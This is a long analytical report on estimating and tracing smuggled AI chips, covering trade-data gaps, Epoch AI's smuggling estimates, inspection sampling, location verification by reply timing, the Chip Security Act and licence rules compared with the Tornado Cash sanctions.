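Finding all 136,000 chips in Malaysia would not necessarily clear Megaspeed, because it would still have needed a licence if its ultimate parent was based in China. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. NVIDIA has said that the company has no Chinese shareholders, and a stock count can't resolve that disagreement.

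### Malaysia's exports and China's imports

Investigators can use the same method on whole countries, because one country's exports should reappear as another's imports. China has recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia has recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap were all AI servers at about $280,000 each, the price in the Earthmade transaction, it would represent about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 chips.

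Smuggling could produce such a gap. The exporter has a reason to name a false destination, but the Chinese importer has much less to hide because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, according to Epoch AI. An exporter in Malaysia could therefore declare that a server is going to Thailand, and the importer could still describe it accurately when it enters China.

Ordinary trade can produce the same pattern. Customs agencies generally record imports by the country where the goods were made, but exports by the destination the exporter knows about. If a server is assembled in Malaysia, sold to a dealer in Hong Kong and then resold to Shanghai, China can record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The two countries may also put the same machine under different product codes, or record a shipment in different years. Import values normally include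 freight and insurance, but these add only a small percentage and can't explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Not every server contains controlled chips, so some of the trade may have been entirely legal.

An analyst could test the innocent explanation by checking whether Hong Kong and Singapore recorded enough reexports of Malaysian servers to account for the gap. The analyst could also compare the gap with that for a product nobody needs to smuggle, such as office printers. If printers showed a similar mismatch, the server figures would be weak evidence of diversion.

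The gap could also be too small. Servers declared as tea at both borders would be missing from both countries' server figures, so comparing the totals would not reveal them.

### Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling

Adding up known cases gives a minimum only if the allegations are true, and it leaves out smuggling that nobody noticed. Epoch AI tried to correct for both problems. It estimated smuggling through the end of 2025 in two ways, from the chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale in China, and combined the results. It measured the total in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. A newer B200 counts as roughly 2.5. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

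The diversion model starts with a list of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together they allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or missing.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| All others | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |

Two cases therefore make up almost 90 percent of the total, and one of them is the disputed gap at Megaspeed. Epoch AI allows for the uncertainty by assuming that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China, and that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers did. It also assumes that about 80 percent of what the reports allege is accurate.

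The next step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. It draws on estimated detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose many earlier shipments.

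A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this rate. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the others add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Taking 80 percent of that for accuracy leaves 153,000. The estimated total is then:

- about 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent
- about 610,000 at 25 percent
- about 190,000 at 80 percent

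Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of about 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for nearly the whole range. The total also depends on how many of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips went to China. At a 25 percent detection rate, the simplified total is about 430,000 if none did and about 790,000 if all did.

The resale model multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, it assumes 20 to 200 vendors and raises the upper limit on sales per vendor to a yearly rate of 40,000 chips for April to July, when the United States was blocking the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months, almost $400 million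 of it through one reseller. Because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI assumes about 82 percent of the chips pass through vendors and scales the result up to include the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two models, with more weight on diversion, gives an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

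The combined interval is probably too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than that of either model because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, and a low draw from one is usually paired with a higher draw from the other. Averaging this way is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but both rely on press reports from the same period, and several cases appear in both sets of evidence. If journalists exaggerated the trade, both results would be too high.

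Serial numbers could give a better estimate of the detection rate than comparisons with tax evasion. Suppose investigators read the numbers on 200 smuggled servers in China, chosen more or less at random, and find that 50 came from cases they already knew about. The detection rate would be about 25 percent. At present, Epoch AI can't tell how much of the $1 billion reported by the Financial Times overlaps with the Supermicro servers, which allegedly reached China in the same months.

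### Other estimates and NVIDIA's position

For 2024, Epoch AI's median estimate of 169,000 chips is close to Grunewald and Fist's 140,000. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from them. Grunewald and Fist also tried to count stock directly. Chinese sellers who stated their quantities offered an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers may also advertise the same servers, or a seller may list chips it hopes to obtain after finding a buyer.

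*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates a total of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Its median for 2025 rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000, after news of the Supermicro indictment. Another indictment could easily move the estimate as much again.

ChinaTalk also compared two estimates of all the computing power available to Chinese companies, one that adds up the supply and one that works backwards from what China's AI models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But the supply estimate includes between 600,000 and 1.8 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, a range whose width is more than twice the smuggling estimate. Smuggling could therefore be far higher or lower than ChinaTalk estimates, and the two totals could still match.

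C4ADS counted only chips that appear in documents. It found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 per chip, the shipments would contain around 440 chips. Together, the purchases and shipments equal about 0.1% of the number of chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

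| Source | Period | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | 56 chips and $13.4 million of shipments | A count, with no range |

The C4ADS figures don't contradict the others. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since few smugglers leave the chip's name in a public record. The findings are better evidence of who buys the chips and how they travel than of how many there are. By all three models' estimates, smugglers probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but these estimates all depend on guesses about what nobody saw.

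In 2025 NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. But on 3 December 2026 he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happens after NVIDIA has sold the chips to computer manufacturers. His written testimony for that hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), contains no estimate of its scale. Outsiders now have to reconstruct R from customs records, so NVIDIA could improve the public estimates considerably by publishing how many chips it and its partners shipped to each country, even without naming customers.

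### How many servers an inspector must check

The number on hand, H, depends on inspections, and counting every server in a large data centre takes time. An inspector can check a random sample instead. Suppose a fraction f of the units are dummies, and the inspector's test recognises a dummy with probability s. Each check then exposes a dummy with probability s × f and fails to do so with probability 1 − s × f. If the checks are independent, the probability that n of them find at least one dummy is

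P = 1 − (1 − s × f)ⁿ

The table gives the results when one unit in ten is a dummy.

| Chance that the test recognises a dummy | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| s = 0.1 | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| s = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A good test matters more than a large sample. With a perfect test, 30 checks are enough for most purposes, while a test that recognises one dummy in ten needs about 300 to do as well. If the test can't recognise dummies at all, even a full count won't reveal them, as allegedly happened in Supermicro's audit of Company-1. Switching a machine on and requesting attestation would bring s, the probability that the test recognises a dummy, much closer to 1.

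The middle row is probably too optimistic, because an inspector who is fooled by one dummy is likely to be fooled by the next. Suppose s = 0.1 means that one inspector in ten recognises every dummy and the other nine recognise none. Thirty checks by one inspector then succeed with probability 0.1 × 0.96, or about 10 percent instead of 26. More checks by the same inspector can't raise the chance of success above 10 percent, so a different inspector or a different test would be better.

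The formula also assumes that the inspector chooses the units. If the owner chooses them, or has enough warning to put real servers at the front, the inspector may never reach a dummy.

Inspectors can find dummies by sampling from the shelves, but to find missing chips they have to pick serial numbers from the sales records. At Megaspeed, if 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing and nobody had forged any serial numbers, ten serial numbers picked at random from a complete list would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. A sample that small could show that chips were missing, but estimating how many would take a larger one.

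An owner with several sites could also show the same servers twice by moving them between visits. Inspectors can prevent this by recording serial numbers or visiting all the sites on the same day. They also have to look inside the machines, because an owner can remove the chips and leave the servers in place. Tom's Hardware mentions smuggling cases in which companies removed the chips from servers after an inspection. The counts were presumably correct on the day, but inspectors could not tell from them where the chips would be a week later.

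## Checking where a chip is now

If a chip is switched on and connected to the internet, its maker or a government can check where it is by timing how long it takes to reply to a message. This is called location verification. It can be done far more often than an inspector can visit, and it needs no record of who bought or shipped the chip.

### Timing a reply

The check uses a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place. Grunewald describes the procedure in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In outline:

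1. The server sends the chip a fresh random challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge, as in attestation, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

No signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes T seconds and the signal travels at speed v, the distance to the chip is at most

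d = v × T / 2

Light covers about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in optical fibre.

| Round trip | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

A cautious verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, because part of the route could be a radio link, which is faster than fibre. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from Hainan, the large island at China's southern tip. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen.

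The true distance is usually well below the maximum because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, that adds 750 km to the vacuum figure. The verifier can subtract the shortest time in which that chip model could sign. Subtracting the typical time would be a mistake, because a chip that signed faster than usual could then be farther away than the calculated maximum.

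The delay in a chip's reply can show that the chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one. No reply can travel faster than light, so a fast reply must come from nearby. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip thousands of kilometres away or in the next room. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post on the method, discusses false alarms from network congestion, which lengthens the delay by a varying amount. The server can remove much of this effect by sending many challenges and keeping the fastest reply, but this doesn't help if the owner slows every reply on purpose.

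For this reason, landmark servers are most useful close to the data centres where the chips are supposed to be. A server in Hong Kong would reveal a chip in Shenzhen only if the chip responded promptly, and a smuggler's customer has no reason to allow that. A server in Kuala Lumpur lets an honest Malaysian owner prove that the chips are still nearby.

### How accurate the method is

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early report from the policy institute IAPS, compared several methods and judged timing the most promising. Transformer and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* report that developers have since demonstrated the timing method on H100 chips.

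With several landmark servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and conclude that the chip is where all the circles overlap. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports making such checks compulsory, describes a system with a dozen or more servers. It gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km) and says this is enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. The two figures are compatible because the first is a typical error and the second is the smallest that can be expected.

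Both figures are for estimates of position, which are less secure than a maximum distance. The verifier estimates position by assuming that a longer delay means a greater distance, so an owner can distort the result by slowing some of the replies. Slowing replies can only increase a maximum distance, which makes it less useful as proof that the chip is where it should be.

An error of 100 km doesn't matter in Kuala Lumpur, which is far from China, but Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule China out, and the chip might take longer than that just to sign it. "Near perfect" is therefore too strong for data centres close to a border. Even the best accuracy can't distinguish neighbouring data centres, so a verifier might not notice if a chip moved to another company across town.

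The method also fails if someone copies the chip's key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its hardware features instead. In small-scale tests, the prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy, but a working system would have to distinguish far more chips.

### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official said the software would be about as precise as other internet-based location services.

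On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. The software lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* summarised earlier reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners.

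Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has not announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, while Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000.

The requirement suits companies like Megaspeed, which actually run data centres. It would be harder to apply to a front company that buys through a distributor, because NVIDIA may not know the company exists. Honest firms have a reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server seller International Computer Concepts, as saying that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips.

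### Trackers in server shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also secretly placed physical trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

A tracker has its own battery, so it works while the server is switched off in a crate, when a timing check is impossible. But if a logistics firm repacks the servers, as one allegedly did for Company-1, a tracker in the packaging may stay behind with the old box. A tracker hidden inside the server works until someone finds it or the battery runs out. To use a tracker, officials also have to suspect a shipment before it leaves. They can then see part of the route, including unrecorded stops, which a timing check can't reveal afterwards.

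### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill required controlled AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Congress has since made the bill more flexible. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft with its edits still visible, extended the first deadline from 180 days to one year. It also allowed methods that involve no electronic check at all. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and in June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan proposed another as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The version from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, accepts any of the following:

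- periodic audits or stock counts at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that controls them or from another organisation the Commerce Department considers reliable
- timing checks with a landmark server, using software or firmware
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a country of concern

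Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the amendment, has said every chip leaving the United States should be tagged to show which country it goes to. The amendment would let a company comply without tags if Commerce accepted audits from it instead.

The two texts also differ in ways that matter to a tracer.

| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a country of concern |
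| What triggers a report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, if Commerce decides to require such reports |
| Who may have to supply data for a government record | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips |

The change to reporting could help investigators. Under the July draft, a company that avoided learning about diversion would have had nothing to report. Under the amendment, Commerce could require a company to report a chip simply because the chip had stopped responding, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. But the amendment only allows Commerce to require reporting, whereas the draft made it compulsory.

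The amendment would also let Commerce record the location and current user of every covered chip. That is much of what a transfer registry needs, and Commerce could demand data from far more than just licence holders. The main requirement applies when chips are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would do little about chips already in China.

If the amendment became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommended methods by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue the final rules by the end of the year. Commerce would have considerable control over how strict the rules are, because they would have to follow its own recommendations. It could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they placed too great a burden on US competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. Commerce would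 have until the end of 2028 to assess possible improvements, and up to two more years to make them compulsory.

### Where the bill stands

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own. Lawmakers then negotiated over whether to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the final bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report of 3 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support for the first time.

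The fullest account, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), draws on Bloomberg's reporting. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only Scott's approval. The package was expected within days. On 3 December, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and the final text could still differ from Huizenga's.

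### Security, cost and lost sales

NVIDIA argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches (mechanisms for disabling a chip remotely) or backdoors, because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill of that name, replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

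That is a little too strong. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which is weaker than a ban. Still, NVIDIA's objection is weak against a timing check, because a chip can sign a challenge without giving anyone control over the chip. Software that answers outside messages could contain flaws, and the amendment would have Commerce study that risk before requiring stronger mechanisms. The amendment also says the Act must not be read as an order to "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The July draft lacked the word "meaningfully", so the newer text seems to allow a small loss of security.

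The industry has also questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because the company would be unlikely to impose a tool on its customers if it thought the tool couldn't work.

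The equipment should be cheap. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, NVIDIA would need only a firmware update, and a former Intel firmware engineer quoted there doubts that it would take much work. Fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and the operator could rent them from cloud companies. Even at $10,000 a year each, 500 servers would cost $5 million a year, about the price of 18 of the AI servers in the Earthmade transaction. Following up on chips that don't respond would probably cost more, because it takes staff and visits.

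Lost sales are harder to estimate. A foreign buyer may prefer a chip whose location the US government can't check, if a competitor sells one that is good enough. Rudometkin worries that the licensing rules of November 2026 will slow sales to properly vetted customers and end up "vilifying an entire region", though he was not talking about location checks. Supporters expect the checks to help exports. The amendment would have Commerce consider looser controls for chips with approved mechanisms, so a Malaysian buyer might accept monitoring in return for faster approval. That depends on Commerce, since the amendment asks only for recommendations.

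### Chips kept offline

Some data centres keep their chips disconnected from the internet for security, so a landmark server can't reach them. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill allows on-site audits there. Allowing audits avoids banning a legitimate practice, but it brings back the weaknesses of inspections.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the word "periodic" in the March text, a word Huizenga's amendment keeps. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits instead, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummies in the Supermicro case support the point. The amendment doesn't prevent surprise audits, so Commerce could fix this in its rules.

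Like other ways of tracing hardware, a location check also can't reveal that a Chinese company is renting the chip remotely.

### Breaks in the chain matter less

A location check can make up for missing sales records if a tracer only wants to know whether a chip has left its permitted region. If a chip passed through four resellers and none reported a sale, a prompt reply from the chip to a server in Kuala Lumpur would still show that it wasn't in China.

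The check can also help identify a diverted lot. For example, the reseller that sold 1,000 chips in ten lots of 100 didn't record which serial numbers went to which customer. If its customers are in ten different cities and the check finds 100 chips in each of nine, the chips unaccounted for are the tenth customer's. Investigators use similar elimination to link mixer deposits to withdrawals, but they rely on past transfers instead of present locations. If several customers were in the same city, investigators couldn't tell their chips apart by location and would need a record of which customer received which chips.

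Bitcoin has no equivalent of a location check, because a coin is an entry in a ledger copied on computers all over the world. A tracer could perhaps locate a computer that holds the key to a coin, but the owner could copy the key to another country in seconds without changing the ledger. A chip is in one place at a time, and moving it to another country usually takes hours or days.

### When a chip stops answering

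A smuggler's simplest response is to keep the chip offline. Suppose a check covers 10,000 chips, of which 100 have been diverted and never reply. If repairs, power cuts or network faults also keep 2 percent of the other 9,900 from replying on a given day, that adds 198 chips, for a total of 298. The chance that a chip that doesn't reply has been diverted is then about one in three, compared with one in a hundred for any chip before the check.

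A chip's silence is a good reason to question its owner, but it doesn't prove that the chip was stolen or show where it is. Investigators can learn more from how long chips stay silent and who owns them. Network faults usually end within hours or days, and ordinary failures are likely to be spread among many owners. If 100 chips belonging to one customer went silent in the same week and stayed silent for months, investigators would have good reason to visit that customer.

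Neither stored chips nor switched-off chips would respond to a location check, so the check couldn't show whether Megaspeed's missing chips were in boxes or switched off in China.

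## What regulators do when tracing fails: restricting the intermediary

A regulator that can't tell which coins or chips are illicit can still restrict the businesses that handle them. It then treats everything that passes through a service, a company or a country as suspect, much as the poison rule taints every output of a transaction that has even one stolen input. The United States did this to Tornado Cash in 2022 and, less severely, to chip buyers in five countries in November 2026.

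### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use the service without a licence. Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. But $7 billion was roughly all the money that had ever entered the service. If almost 30 percent of it was illicit, as tracing firms estimated, the sanctions covered about $2 billion of illicit money and about $5 billion of other money.

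The sanctions also affected people who had never used the service. Within days, someone sent small sums from Tornado Cash to the public addresses of celebrities, who couldn't refuse them. Treasury replied that it would not prioritize enforcement in such cases. It also let people who still had money in the pools apply for a licence to withdraw it.

Six Tornado Cash users sued Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts are not property, because nobody, including the developers, can stop anyone else from using them. Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025, and the following month a Texas court barred Treasury from enforcing the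 original listing.

Using Tornado Cash is therefore no longer a sanctions offence in itself, but laundering stolen money through it is still a crime. Prosecutors have also pursued its developers. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

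The appeal ruling on Tornado Cash protects only software that nobody controls. Treasury also sanctioned the custodial mixers Blender and Sinbad, which had operators. A chip reseller with an office and a bank account is much more like those two mixers than like Tornado Cash.

### What happened to the pool

Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply after the sanctions. Its 100-ether pool had received 30,110 deposits by the end of August 2022, or about 940 a month since it opened in late 2019. A separate count found 30,301 by October. The difference of about 191 over a month or two suggests that monthly deposits fell by at least 80 percent. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different studies and the price of ether had also fallen that year. A 2024 study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found an immediate fall in use.

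In March 2024, the tracing firm Elliptic reported that North Korean hackers had returned to Tornado Cash after US authorities seized Sinbad, the mixer they had been using instead.

If honest users are more likely than thieves to obey a restriction, it makes the remaining money more suspect. Suppose a pool receives 100 deposits a month, 30 of them illicit. If 80 percent of the honest depositors leave and all the thieves stay, 14 honest deposits and 30 illicit ones remain. The illicit share rises from 30 to 68 percent, so a tracer who suspects every withdrawal is right about two times in three. The thieves also have fewer deposits to hide among, but 56 honest depositors have lost a service they used lawfully.

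### How exchanges screen deposits

Exchanges also restrict mixed coins, usually with software from a tracing company. If the coins passed through other wallets before the deposit, the software typically reports the deposit's exposure, the share of its value that comes from a risky source.

For example, if 2 of the 20 ether a customer deposits came through a mixer, the deposit has an exposure of 10 percent. An exchange that blocks deposits with any exposure applies the poison rule. One that allows exposure of up to 25 percent applies the haircut rule with a threshold, which a thief can evade by diluting stolen ether with enough clean ether.

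The choice of tracing software can matter as much as the threshold. Tippe and Deckers tested two tracing services, and their risk scores for one address differed so much that an exchange accepting scores of up to 30 percent would have taken coins from that address with one service and refused them with the other.

An exchange can't prevent a deposit from arriving on the blockchain, but it can decline to credit the customer and ask where the money came from. The customer is under suspicion at first, but an honest Tornado Cash user can clear themselves with a proof that links the withdrawal to the original deposit.

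### Licences for five countries

BIS's November 2026 rule, with its licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, puts chip buyers in a similar position. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though BIS issued it, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Accounts differ on who must file the reports that exempt US-headquartered buyers from the licence. Stan writes that the exempt companies must file monthly, while Morrison Foerster reads the duty as falling on the chip supplier. This matters for tracing because only a supplier's report provides a check on what the buyer says.

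The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by saying that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The prosecutions partly support this, since four of the five US cases involve buyers or shipping routes in Southeast Asia. Local controls were also limited. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres reveal who uses them. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for US AI chips to leave the country, but smugglers who falsely declare servers as other goods, such as tea, won't apply for one.

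Requiring a licence also makes violations easier to prove. If investigators find new chips at a Malaysian company that needed a licence and didn't have one, they don't have to show that the chips were going to China. They still have to establish when the company got the chips, because those that arrived before 19 November 2026 may have been legal without a licence.

The rule puts pressure on governments too. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It can also add countries to the list of five, which may be necessary if smugglers move their front companies elsewhere, but each addition would subject more legitimate buyers to the rule.

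| Restriction | What it treats as suspect | How an honest user can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash sanctions, until 2025 | All use of the service | Apply to Treasury for a licence |
| Exchange screening | Deposits with too much exposure | Explain where the coins came from |
| Entity List | All controlled sales to a named company | The seller applies for a licence |
| November 2026 rule | Advanced chips going to or within five countries | The seller applies for a licence, or the buyer qualifies as US-headquartered |

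### Nine honest shipments for each diverted one

Suppose 1,000 shipments go to the five countries in a year and smugglers divert 100 of them. A licence requirement then adds the cost and delay of an application to nine legitimate shipments for every diverted one.

A licence does less harm than a ban because most honest applicants should get one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed shipments would be diverted. If officials refuse 80 percent of the bad applications and wrongly refuse 5 percent of the honest ones, they stop 80 bad shipments and 45 honest ones, so 64 percent of their refusals are correct. Of the 875 shipments they approve, 20 are bad, so the diverted share falls from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent. These success rates are invented, and officials would do worse if they saw only convincing forgeries.

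The burden also depends on how common diversion is in the countries covered. If smuggled chips are about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, as Epoch AI estimates, a worldwide licence would cover about 32 honest chips of average power for each smuggled one. A rule limited to the countries that smugglers use should do better. If all the smuggled chips passed through the five countries, the ratio would depend on how much of the world's capacity went there:

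| Share of world capacity shipped to the five countries | Share of those shipments diverted | Honest capacity per diverted unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 10% | 9 |
| 60% | 5% | 19 |

Given Epoch AI's range for total smuggling, the 10 percent in the middle row could be anywhere from about 4 to 24 percent. Some smugglers also use other routes, which would lower all the figures.

The exception for US-headquartered buyers reduces the burden if those buyers are mostly honest. If they account for 500 of the 900 honest shipments and none of the bad ones, only four honest shipments need a licence for each bad one. But Janford Realtor, Hao Global and Earthmade were all American companies. Their orders would not automatically have qualified for the exception, which depends on who receives the chips abroad. A smuggler could try to set up a US company and name its Malaysian branch as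 the final user.

Some evidence suggests that US companies can be a weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found US-based companies with Chinese owners leasing or selling advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China already needs a licence. A company owned by individual Chinese investors may be harder to classify. But it would at least have to lie in reports to the US government, and US prosecutors could reach anyone who ran it from the United States.

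### Objections from buyers and governments

BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, but the rule already applies.

*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) cites a Thai industry source who said data centres would face higher costs, slower purchases and more work checking customers. The source expected American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google to gain an advantage, because they could get chips without the licence. This objection to the exception is reasonable, because an honest Thai company bears a burden that its American competitor avoids, even if both would use the chips in the same way.

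In Malaysia, bankers told Teoh on 13 November that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. The rule had not yet come out, but the industry already expected new controls. Jensen Huang had also just resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and lenders were worried about data centres' dealings with Megaspeed, so the rule can't explain all of the delay.

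Later evidence is mostly opinion. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a property consultant says investors have become more selective but have not left the market. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project says up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The same source explains that operators reserve large amounts of electricity before they have customers, so some of those projects might have failed anyway. Still, Malaysia has a lot at stake, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026.

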